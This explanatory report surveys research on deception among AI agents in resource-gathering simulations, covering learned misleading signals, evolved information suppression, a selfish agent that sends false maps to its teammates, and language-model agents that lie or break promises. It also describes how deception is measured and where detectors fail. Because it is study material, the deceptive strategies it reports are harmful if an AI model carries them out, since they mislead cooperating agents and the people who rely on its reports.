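# Deception, reputation and verification among AI agents in resource-gathering simulations

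## What these simulations are and what counts as deception in them

In a resource-gathering simulation, several computer-controlled agents collect something limited, such as apples on a grid, and each agent's actions affect what the others can get. Researchers use these simulations to study cooperation and conflict under conditions they can set and repeat. Many are agent-based models, in which the agents follow explicit rules and the researcher observes how the group behaves. In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind published two games whose agents instead learn by trial and error. More recently, researchers have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the agents.

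Once simulated agents can send messages and remember what others did, they raise questions familiar from human societies: whether they mislead each other, whether any of them spend resources to check what they are told, and whether a cheat's bad reputation can spread when nobody is in charge of the records. The answers depend a good deal on the simulation's rules and on how deception is defined.

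### How a simulation runs

These simulations run in steps or rounds. At each step, every agent receives an observation, usually of only part of the world, and picks one action from a fixed set. The program then calculates the combined effect of the actions, updates the world and gives out any rewards.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, one of the simplest of these simulations. Two players move around a grid, and each sees a window of coloured pixels that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. A player can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple then disappears for a fixed number of frames. Two hits from the beam remove the rival from the game, also for a fixed number of frames. Hits earn no reward,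 so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples came back slowly or where the beam removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful.

In Gathering, apples always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game, now usually called Harvest, in which they may not. The chance that an apple reappears at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the spot: zero with none, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more than four. Agents can therefore destroy the resource by eating it, and a stripped area stays empty until the game resets at 1,000 steps.

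Designers vary these elements freely. In HarvestPatch, a variant in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies permanently when its last apple is gone. The beam there works as a fine, taking 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the target. Researchers still use this family of games, as shown by *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite for testing learning agents in them.

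Simulations with language models use text instead of pixels. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) run a game in which each agent holds blocks that represent polluting industry, clean industry and military power. All agents depend on a shared stock of blocks that represents the biosphere, and if it runs out, everybody loses. On its turn, an agent may build, convert one type of industry into the other, or attack a neighbour. If an agent with five military blocks attacks one with three, the attacker loses three, keeps two, and may take up to two of the defender's industry blocks. In some conditions, agents can also declare whom they intend to attack next.

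A learning agent needs a numerical reward, but a language-model agent typically gets only a goal in its prompt. In one simulation from Shi's *The Structure of Deception* (2026), for example, four agents have one-sentence goals and can add what they gather to a settlement's common store.

### Why gathering is a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The textbook case has two players who each either cooperate or defect. Write R for what each gets when both cooperate and P for what each gets when both defect. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator is left with. Leibo and colleagues use the standard conditions:

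R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The third condition ensures that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. The last one gives the motive for defecting, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. With R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

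In a grid world, cooperation and defection are properties of a whole way of behaving, which researchers call a policy, rather than of a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated policies learned where apples were plentiful, which rarely fired, as cooperators, and policies learned in harsh conditions, which fired often, as defectors. They played these policies against each other and used the average takings as the payoffs R, P, S and T. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed arises because a player who removes its rival can take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to knock each other out alternately, so each gets some.

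Harvest adds the tragedy of the commons. An agent that takes an apple keeps the whole apple, while the loss of future growth falls on everyone nearby. As long as an agent's share of that loss is smaller than its gain, it does best to keep eating, and an agent that holds back leaves more for the others. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent, alone on a map, learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For roughly 900 episodes the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many per episode as before. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time.

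Neither game lets agents talk. Where a designer adds a message channel, the messages are normally what economists call cheap talk: they don't directly affect payoffs, and they bind nobody. The standard model, which Shi summarises, comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. How much the receiver learns depends on how closely their interests align. If their interests roughly agree, the sender will report honestly but coarsely (there is "a lot" of food in the north, or "not much"). If their interests are completely opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message. There is also always an equilibrium in which messages are noise and receivers ignore them. Since lying carries no penalty in itself, any penalty has to come from elsewhere, for example from a listener who remembers the lie.

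### Three kinds of agent, and what "emergent" can mean

Papers in this field often report that deception or cooperation "emerged". The term is best used here for behaviour that arose from the agents' interaction and that nobody programmed, told the agents to do, or directly rewarded. How much behaviour this definition excludes depends on the kind of agent.

A rule-based agent does what its programmer wrote. Bhandary and colleagues use such agents, with fixed preferences for production and attack, as a baseline for comparison with language models. Their attacks are not emergent, because the rules provide for them. Only patterns in the group can be emergent, such as a collapse that no rule specifies. With evolved agents, the designer chooses how to measure success but does not specify how the agents behave. A program copies the more successful agents with small random changes over many generations.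 *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) cites work in which teams of robots competing for food evolved misleading signals in this way.

Agents that learn by reinforcement adjust their conduct during their own lifetimes. The learners in Gathering and Harvest keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that action a will bring in situation s. At first they act at random, and by the end of training they mostly take the action with the highest estimate and try a random one about a tenth of the time. After each step they correct the estimate:

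Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, α the size of the correction, and γ (0.99 in both games) the weight on future rewards. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not reason about what they are learning. The environment therefore keeps changing as the others learn. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of deception among such learners, Chelărescu (2021) warns that methods built for a single agent lose their guarantees in these conditions.

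For these agents "emergent" has a fairly strong meaning. Game theorists usually write strategies such as tit-for-tat into their models by hand. Perolat and colleagues specified only apples and a beam, and nobody told the agents that reducing the population would preserve the orchard. Aitchison and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded deception directly. In their game soldiers do not know which side the others are on, and some agents receive a bonus for hiding their own. Such an agent estimates the factor ρ by which seeing its action would change an onlooker's belief in its true role. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive whenever the action makes the true role look less likely. These agents did learn to mislead, and the bonus supplied roughly a quarter of their reward.

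Language-model agents usually learn nothing during a run. At each turn, the program assembles a prompt from the rules, the goal and a summary of recent events, and the model returns text that the program treats as a message or an action. Some set-ups are much more elaborate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents roles such as "conflict mediator", more than 120 software tools and three kinds of memory. The agents live in a town where those that neglect their resources gradually lose the ability to act.

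If such an agent lies although its prompt never mentions lying, researchers call the lie emergent, which fits the definition above. But the model's training text is full of bluffs, frauds, broken promises and ruined reputations, along with a good deal of game theory. *AI Deception*, a large survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), lists imitation of training data as the most basic source of deceptive tendencies. An unprompted lie shows that the situation was enough to elicit behavior the model could already produce, not that the agent invented deception from nothing. A learner that starts with random moves comes closer to doing that.

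Some uses of the word "deception" are even looser. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models playing Among Us, a game in which some players must pose as loyal crew, and describes deception as an emergent property of optimisation. Shi rightly objects that impostors in such a game are instructed to lie.

### "Without central coordination"

The claim that order arises without central coordination should also be read with caution. It means that no authority inside the world assigns roles, keeps records or punishes. Harvest fits this description well. Perolat and colleagues point out that its agents cannot bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official, and the only enforcement is one agent firing its beam at another.

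Many simulations that are considered decentralised rely on records or institutions that the designers built in. In some of Bhandary and colleagues' runs, agents receive information on how well their neighbours' past declarations matched their later actions. The program compiles this record without error or bias, so it is more like a credit report than gossip. Akkil and colleagues let their agents govern themselves, but the designers built the town hall, set the 70% majority that a proposal needs, and gave every agent a file for storing its level of trust in each of the others. Only the decision about what to do with the record stays decentralised in these cases.

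Agents that act independently can also have a central element in their training. Each soldier in Aitchison and colleagues' simulation acts alone, based on what it can see. During training, though, the part of each agent that predicts other agents' beliefs learned from data taken directly from those agents. When a paper calls learning agents decentralised, the term may describe only how they act during play.

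### What counts as deception

This report defines deception by its effect, as a signal or a withholding of information that leads another agent to a false belief and benefits the deceiver. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a widely used version of this definition, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some end other than truth. A later survey by Chen and colleagues, which has the same main title, describes deception as a chain in which a sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts sensibly on that belief, and the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.

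Such definitions are appealing because they can be applied without identifying an agent's intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) even replaces "belief" with acceptance, which means acting as though something were true. An agent that turns away from a full patch of apples after a rival's signal has accepted that the patch is empty, whatever its internal state. The same paper stresses that deception doesn't require a false statement. An agent may deceive its listeners by reporting the two apples it found in the north and leaving out the forty in the south.

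Other researchers want the definition of deception to include intention, and they try to define intention in terms of behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a simple game in which an agent is either weak or strong and a rival wants to attack it only if it is weak. A weak agent deceives the rival if it intentionally causes the rival not to attack, the rival wrongly believes the agent is strong, and the agent does not believe this. "Intentionally" means, roughly, that getting the rival not to attack is reason enough for the agent to choose this policy over another.

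The difference matters when a log contains a false statement. Suppose an agent announces that there is food by the river, and there is none. The listeners make a wasted trip whatever the reason for the claim. The agent may have seen food there that someone has since eaten, in which case the claim is an error. Designers can also plant errors. Bhandary and colleagues tell their agents that clean industry regenerates the biosphere, which is false in their game, and an agent that passed this on would be wrong but honest. Or the agent may never have been near the river, and the model filled a gap with something plausible, as language models do. Or the agent may have made the claim to get the others out of the forest.

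An agent can break a promise innocently if it changes its plan after making the promise. In one of Shi's experiments, a game in which somebody has to volunteer to make a sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often announced that it would volunteer and then backed out. Only 4.5% of these reversals appeared in its private plan beforehand. Shi thinks the model backed out because it saw others volunteer and its contribution was no longer needed.

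Researchers disagree about whether an agent that makes something up when it is unsure is being deceptive. Chen and colleagues say it is not, because the sender gains nothing from the listener's mistake. Shi, who adopts a version of Park and colleagues' definition, counts any output that systematically misleads, and places it on a scale from "behavioural", a by-product of training, to "strategic", where the model selects the falsehood because it misleads. Shi's definition should give higher counts, and counts made under the two definitions are not comparable. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, that the broad definition works for classifying risks but is too coarse to explain why a model produced a given falsehood. Chen and colleagues' test of whether the sender benefits is also hard to apply in gathering games, since an invented report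 may send a rival away from the food by luck. A single case like this proves little, so better evidence would be a pattern of false reports in situations where they benefit the sender.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use levels of deception drawn from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door to get out and play in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Researchers can distinguish the last two cases by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Few resource-gathering experiments include this test. Language models are harder still to assess, because a model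 in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceiver as an actor would. Smith and colleagues think that a model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish at best, and that there may sometimes be no fact about what they are.

### How researchers measure it

Hardly any experiment follows the whole chain from signal to belief to benefit. Most compare two records and count the mismatches.

One way to identify deception is to compare what an agent says with what it has observed. In Shi's gathering simulation, the program logs everything each agent has seen, and fixed rules check every message against the sender's log. A message counts as fabrication if it makes a claim about a place the sender never visited, as omission if it says nothing happened when the log shows that something did, and as distortion if it uses vague wording such as "some" for five or more units. The rules are clear and repeatable,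 but they also label an agent a fabricator when it passes on a true report it heard from another agent. Checking claims against the actual state of the world would fix this, but it would count invented claims as honest if they happened to be true. Neither method covers agents that say nothing or shows whether anyone believed a message.

Researchers can also compare an agent's words with its later actions. Bhandary and colleagues check each declared attack against what the agent does on its next turn. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) compares the reviews that a language-model manager writes with the capital it then moves. The paper rightly does not claim to establish intent, because a mismatch could reflect either a false promise or a change of mind. This kind of comparison also does not detect lies about facts.

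To judge whether a model intended to deceive, some experimenters ask it for a private plan before it speaks. In a set of repeated games, Shi has the model write a plan that only the experimenter reads, then make a public announcement, then act. A promise is broken when the action differs from the announcement. Shi counts the broken promise as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the plan, and as impulsive if the announcement matched it. The premeditation rate is the share of broken promises that were premeditated.

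This measure is the most informative of the common ones, but it rests on the weakest evidence. The plan is just more text from the same model, and *Language-Action Decoupling* cites findings that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent the real cause of its answer. Asking for a plan may also make a model plan when it otherwise wouldn't, and Shi concedes that labelling the stages "plan", "announcement" and "action" may itself prompt a model to think about the gap between them. Plans are also hard to classify. In the gathering simulation, where Shi compared plans with free-form messages, a simple keyword search wrongly flagged plans as deceptive about 94% of the time, because a phrase like "be strategic about sharing" can have many meanings. Using a second language model as a judge reduced false alarms to below 5%.

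A written plan may be the only evidence of strategic silence, the planned withholding of information, because it involves no false message or broken promise. Agents that learn by reinforcement don't write plans, so researchers have only their signals and conduct to examine.

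## How cheating and misleading signals arise in agents that learn by trial and error

An agent that starts with random moves has no human tricks to copy, so if it learns to mislead others, the cause must be what earned it reward. A small example with one patch of food shows most of the mechanism.

### When silence pays, and when a lie pays more

A forager finds a patch that holds 12 units of food. Alone, it can eat 6 before the patch expires. If it signals, three other agents join it and each of the four eats 3. Staying silent is therefore better for an agent rewarded for its own food (6 units against 3), but signalling is better for one rewarded for the team's total (12 against 6).

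The agent can learn either habit without any notion of honesty. Each time it finds a patch, it either signals or stays silent, and the correction rule for Q(s, a) moves the estimate for that option towards the reward that follows. Under individual reward, the estimate settles near 3 for signalling and near 6 for silence, so the agent learns to stay silent.

If each of the four agents finds one such patch and they all signal, each eats 3 units at every patch, for a total of 12. If they all stay silent, each eats 6. A silent agent among three signallers eats 6 at its own patch and 3 at each of the others, for a total of 15, while a lone signaller among three silent agents eats only 3. These payoffs have the same order as those of a prisoner's dilemma, so selfish learners will tend to stay silent and eat 6 units each instead of 12.

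Many cases lie between pure selfishness and a shared team reward. Suppose the finder values each unit that another agent eats at r units of its own food. Signalling is then worth 3 + 9r and silence 6, so the finder should signal if r is above one third. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping spreads when rb − c > 0, where c is the cost to the helper (3 units), b the benefit to the others (9 units), and r their genetic relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated groups of foraging robots and found that how altruistically the robots behaved depended on relatedness, cost and benefit.

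Silence of this kind is deceptive when finders normally signal, because a quiet forager then appears to have found nothing. If nobody expects finders to signal, silence leaves the other agents ignorant but gives them no false beliefs.

An outright lie can beat silence only if silence works imperfectly. Let q be the chance that the three rivals stumble on the patch anyway, which would cut the finder's share from 6 to 3. Silence is then worth 6 − 3q on average. Suppose the finder can instead send a false signal that points somewhere else, that the rivals follow it with probability b, and that sending it costs c. The lie is worth 6 − 3q(1 − b) − c, so it beats silence when

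3qb > c.

If the rivals would find the patch half the time, an agent that stays silent gets 4.5 units on average, while one that tells a lie everyone believes gets 6, provided the lie uses no resources. If the rivals would never find the patch, or if they ignore signals, lying gets the agent no more than staying silent.

The value of b depends on how often signals are true. If following a true signal brings a listener 3 units, following a false one brings nothing, and searching alone brings 1, the listener should follow signals as long as more than a third of them are true. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form of this condition, called the obedience constraint, under which a receiver acts on a sender's advice only while that is its best choice given what it believes after receiving that advice. In that paper's setting, the sender commits publicly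 to a signalling rule. Foragers make no such commitment, so listeners have to learn from wasted trips how far to trust a signal. Every false signal lowers their estimate of the average return from following, and once that estimate drops below 1, they stop responding to honest signallers as well as liars.

Trust in signals is thus a commons, like the apples in Harvest. A liar keeps the whole gain from its lie but bears only part of the damage, which can be considerable even among rivals. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two foragers that split rewards and can each explore in search of a distant one. They can get stuck in an equilibrium where both explore, although each would do better if only one did. Letting an agent respond to a cue that its competitor has found food often removes this equilibrium, with gains of up to 20.9% in their combined payoff.

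### Robots that evolved to hide food

Evolution is a slower form of trial and error, in which each robot keeps the same controller all its life. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues used evolution to find out when foraging robots would share information about food, in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). They worked mainly in a physics simulator and later transferred evolved controllers to real robots, which behaved the same way.

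Ten robots searched an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one. A robot gained a point for every 50-millisecond cycle it spent at the food and lost a point for every cycle at the poison, over ten one-minute trials.

Every robot also had a ring of blue light that the others could see, but the designers gave it no meaning. A neural network with only 30 connections steered the robot and switched the light on or off. The robot's genome set the strength of each connection, and these strengths were random in the first generation. There was no penalty for shining the light, but attracting other robots to the food was a disadvantage because only eight fitted around it at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

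Floreano and colleagues varied which robots shared a colony and which reproduced. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program bred the next generation either from the best 20% of individual robots or from all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, alongside control colonies with the blue lights disabled.

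| Colony members | Selection of | Foraging with lights, compared with controls | Signalling that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Better | Light near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individuals | Better | Light near food or near poison, with weaker poison signalling |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Better | Light near food or near poison, with weaker poison signalling |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worse | Light far from food in all 20 runs |

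This pattern follows from the patch example. Clones have a relatedness r of 1, so calling the others helps spread a robot's genes even when robots reproduce individually. When whole colonies reproduce, a robot's genes spread only if its colony does well, so selection acts like a team reward. Only unrelated robots that reproduce individually have neither reason to share.

Some honest codes worked better than others. Among clones under colony selection, runs in which robots lit up at the food and moved towards light scored 259.6 on average, compared with 197.0 for runs in which they lit up at the poison and (in all but one case) avoided light. A robot at the food can keep signalling while it eats, and others can see its light over the crowd. None of the poison-signalling runs switched to the better code in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would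 have broken the communication system.

In the fourth treatment, robots lit up far from the food, but surprisingly, others still tended to approach the light in 17 of 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues tested this by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot and checking whether it had moved closer after ten time-steps. They trace the attraction to the early generations, when robots flashed at random and most of the light came from the food because robots gathered there. Approaching light was therefore useful, so the behaviour evolved. Robots could then exploit it by shining their lights elsewhere. Consistent with this explanation, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

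This is better evidence of deception than most simulations offer, since it includes a signal, a response by the audience and harm to the colony. The evidence is weakest for the benefit to the individual deceiver, which Floreano and colleagues inferred from the selection regime. The pattern of light could also have another explanation, since robots that simply learned to go dark at the food would also shine more elsewhere.

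### Suppressing information instead of falsifying it

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined unrelated robots under individual selection more closely. In one experiment, they made every robot flash at random half of the time. From the third generation on, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere because robots stayed there, and after nine generations robots consistently approached the light. Since the flashing was random, the light was an inadvertent cue to the food's location rather than a signal.

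To measure how much the light revealed, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. Call these shares p₁ to p₄. The uncertainty about the food's direction is the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all four shares are equal. The information in the light is then

I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39,

which is 0 if brightness is no guide to the food and 1 if it is a perfect one.

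In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. Information rose to 0.12 by generation 16 as robots became good at finding food, then fell steeply until about generation 46 as they stopped lighting up at the food. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food.

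Concealment was incomplete, however, and 11.2% of robots still shone more than half the time they were at the food. Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback effect. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that shines at the food attracts fewer competitors and loses less. Selection against shining therefore weakens, and random mutation is enough to keep some robots shining. The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. Selection against shining at the food rose with the robots' attraction to light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

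In a further test, researchers lowered the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up at the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The information in the light did not fall, though, because more robots found the food and even their rare flashes added up.

A robot can signal falsely by lighting up away from food, or suppress its signal by staying dark near food. The later study mostly supports suppression for this type of robot. Light remained slightly informative about where food was, and robots still approached it on average, which would be odd if most of it were a lure. But suppression alone does not explain why the deceptive colonies in the earlier study did worse than colonies with no lights, since robots that only went dark should have done about as well. Some of the light must have drawn robots to the wrong places, whether or not it evolved for that reason.

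### Learned messages that mislead a team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studies agents with a much richer channel than the robots' single blue light, which allows only crude deception. In the main task, six agents on a grid earn reward for entering squares that no agent has covered yet. The number of squares is limited, so each square one agent covers is lost to the others. Each agent sees only its surroundings, encodes what it sees as a list of numbers and sends the list to its neighbours. The code has no preset meaning, and the agents develop it during training.

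Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team, in which every agent learned to raise the whole team's rewards. In the second stage, they froze the team's policies and replaced one member with a selfish agent, which they trained to raise only its own reward. Finally, they let the team resume training with the selfish agent present. They also ran the second stage with a selfish agent that could not send messages. The table gives the average reward per agent for the main task and two others. In one, the reward is confined to half of the map. In the other, 16 agents must reach assigned places without blocking each other.

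| Task | Selfish agent, no messages | Selfish agent, with messages | Selfish agent, after team retrains | Team before selfish agent | Team facing its messages | Team after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage of half the map | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

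Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 112% to 229%. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had observed. The cooperative agents' messages decoded to roughly what they had seen, but the selfish agent's decoded to false maps of which squares it had covered. These messages made the team members' own estimates of coverage wrong. When the agents worked in physically separate areas and did not compete for squares, being able to send messages made no difference to performance.

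Nobody rewarded the agent for lying. The training method did, however, give it a good deal of help. It adjusted the selfish agent's parameters θ along

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇θ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ(s) ],

where πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given the agents' observations z, and Aₙ measures how much better than expected things turned out for the selfish agent n. The sum runs over all the agents, not just n. Because the others' actions depend on n's messages, the algorithm can trace how a small change in a message would change what each teammate does, and push the message towards whatever benefits n. A real agent would rarely have such a view into its audience. The deceptive content was emergent, but the designers supplied the means to find it quickly, along with listeners that could not learn from being fooled.

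Once the listeners could learn, the team recovered most or all of its loss, and in every task the selfish agent ended up with less than it would have earned without messages. The patch example suggests why, since a lie benefits the liar only while b is high. But only the team was retrained, and it adapted to the selfish agent's existing tricks. Blumenkamp and Prorok left open what happens when both sides keep learning. Other defences work without retraining. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a filter that discounts messages from agents whose actions don't fit them.

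### Theft and fair exchange around a campfire

Agents can cheat without messages, or even a false belief. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a world where agents could trade or steal only by putting food down and picking it up. Fruit grows on the left side of a grid and greens on the right. An agent that eats both in the same step gets a reward of 1, and an agent that eats only one kind gets 0.1. Days and nights last 24 steps each. Agents lose up to 10 points for each step they spend in the dark, unless they are beside a campfire in the middle of the grid. The four agents therefore have time to gather one kind of food each day and then spend the night together with little to do.

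For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents sat around the fire and ate the food they had brought. Then they formed two pairs and learned to trade. Each agent dropped half a unit of food on its own square, swapped places with its partner, and picked up what the partner had left. Over three nights, the four agents exchanged about nine fruits and nine greens, close to the practical maximum.

Two agents could trade more simply by standing on the same square, but these agents swap squares instead. Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance protected against cheats. They took control of one agent in each pair and made it grab its partner's food without leaving any, or drop food and then snatch it back. They tried this with every agent in four training runs, and the partner took back its own offer every time. This caution is surprising because an agent that loses half a unit of food gives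 up only about 0.5 points of reward, while a successful exchange gains it about 4.5. But an agent that can take food without giving any has no reason to learn to trade, so a partner that lets itself be robbed would soon have nobody to trade with.

The agents' defences were specific to threats they had met in training. When Garbus and Pollack made an agent from one pair interfere with another pair, the intruder stole from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored it, some refused to trade while it was nearby, and some stopped trading after the first theft.

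A fifth run with the same settings turned out differently. The purple agent gathered both foods for itself. The blue and orange agents shared a patch of fruit, and the pink agent had the greens. Each night, pink dropped some greens away from the others, orange went to collect them, and pink and blue traded undisturbed. When the experimenters stopped pink from dropping those greens, orange stood in the way of the trade and tried to pick up the food that blue put down.

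Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from research on food sharing in which an owner lets others take food because it isn't worth defending. Their simulation has no fighting, so defending food here means losing a trade. "Protection money" might describe the arrangement just as well, since orange gets food for not interfering. Every agent can see what is happening, so there is no deception. The arrangement arose by chance in one in five runs here, and in three in ten when one food was more plentiful than the other.

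Reciprocal exchange depended heavily on the penalty for being out at night. When the researchers cut the maximum penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out in the dark to gather both foods, traded less and earned less reward overall, even though each step in the dark was penalized less. With no penalty, some agents dropped surplus food that they would never eat, but hardly any gave something in return, and reciprocal exchange did not emerge even after ten days of computing. Garbus and Pollack attribute this to the loss of long, repeated encounters with the same partner, which cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also needs. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the penalty also discourages agents from gathering both foods alone, so removing it takes away part of the reason to trade as well as the time to learn how.

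### When the designers reward deception

Aitchison and colleagues built Rescue the General, a game in which they assigned hidden roles and rewarded some agents for concealing them. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him first. One green player only harvests trees. Only red can see which team others belong to, and the players have no message channel, so red has to mislead through its movements and shots. Red or blue gains 10 points for winning and loses 10 for losing.

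Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus for misleading observers and four without it, then measured the average probability that blue players assigned to each player's true role. The average was 0.707 against red players without the bonus and 0.617 against red players with it. A blue player that knew only its own role and the size of each team would have scored 0.659, so blue players facing red players with the bonus were less accurate than if they had seen none of the game.

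Yet this helped red very little. Its average score rose only at the end of training, from −8.71 to −7.21, so it still usually lost. Blue took longer to learn to beat deceptive opponents, but eventually did. The experiment clearly shows that red created a false belief but only weakly shows that red benefited, which matters if deception requires both.

Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent did learn to deceive without a bonus, but in a very different setting. It had a free message channel, other agents that trusted it and had stopped learning, and a training method that traced its influence on them. Red had to string together a long series of misleading actions in front of opponents that were still learning. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been worth less to red than they expected, or that a useful form of it was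 too hard to find.

The green player, which had no stake in the fight and no bonus, became steadily more deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so blue became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green had to disguise itself to survive. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, one agent's deception can lead another to develop misleading habits, and a designer who looked only at green's own rewards would not have predicted green's behavior.

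A newer experiment with language models also found that agents that deceive more do not necessarily win more. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid against each other and improve through repeated play, and it first measures them before they improve. In single-round bidding, these starting agents already deceived at a rate above 0.84 when the rules did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of falsehoods in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 on the paper's scale, but win rates stayed below 0.12. In bidding over several rounds, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the rules did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. The paper concludes that controlled deception works better than lying as often as possible. This fits the patch example, although permission may have changed the bids in other ways too.

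### When agents can reward each other

In the experiments with robots, grids and campfires, all reward comes from the environment, so an agent can influence what another learns only by changing what happens to the other agent. Some algorithms instead let agents reward each other. In a review, Chelărescu calls this social learning and argues that it lets a deceiver influence its victims' learning unusually directly.

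In Harvest, agents that could give each other rewards learned to avoid stripping the orchard. But Chelărescu imagines one agent in that game with an unlimited supply of gifts. It rewards the others for not exploring, and they learn to stay where they are, leaving it most of the apples. In the patch example, each rival would get 3 units by joining the finder. If the finder gave each of them a gift worth 4 for staying away, they would learn not to come, and the finder would keep its 6 units.

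This is not obviously deception. If the gifts count in full, each rival gets 4 instead of 3, so it benefits from accepting the bribe. The scheme becomes deceptive if the gifts stop once the habit has formed, or if they steer an agent's learning but are worth nothing by the measure that matters, such as apples eaten. Much also depends on where the gifts come from. Chelărescu reports that gifts worked best in Harvest when they were deducted from the giver's own reward. Under that rule, the scheme would fail because the finder would give up 12 units in three bribes to protect a gain of 3.

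None of the work the review covers trained a deceiver of this kind, so its case rests on warnings and related findings. Several groups that built such algorithms noted that an agent might misuse them. Others found that agents designed with something like guilt about unequal rewards could be exploited by agents without it. In the video game StarCraft II, a cooperative team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% when researchers manipulated what a single member observed. This shows how fragile a trained team can be, but no agent in the game had learned the manipulation. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) studies how fragile learning is under deception, using much simpler agents that repeatedly choose among options of unknown value. It illustrates its results with two players allocating resources.

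Chelărescu also considers how an agent might protect itself. It could refuse gifts from agents with a bad reputation, or punish agents that gain an unfair advantage, provided it can tell that the advantage came from deception. It could also test another agent repeatedly and classify it as honest or not. This last method assumes that an agent caught cheating will remain a cheat. But agents that keep learning can stop telling a lie that no longer works, or start lying after they pass the test.

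## False reports, broken promises and silence among language-model agents

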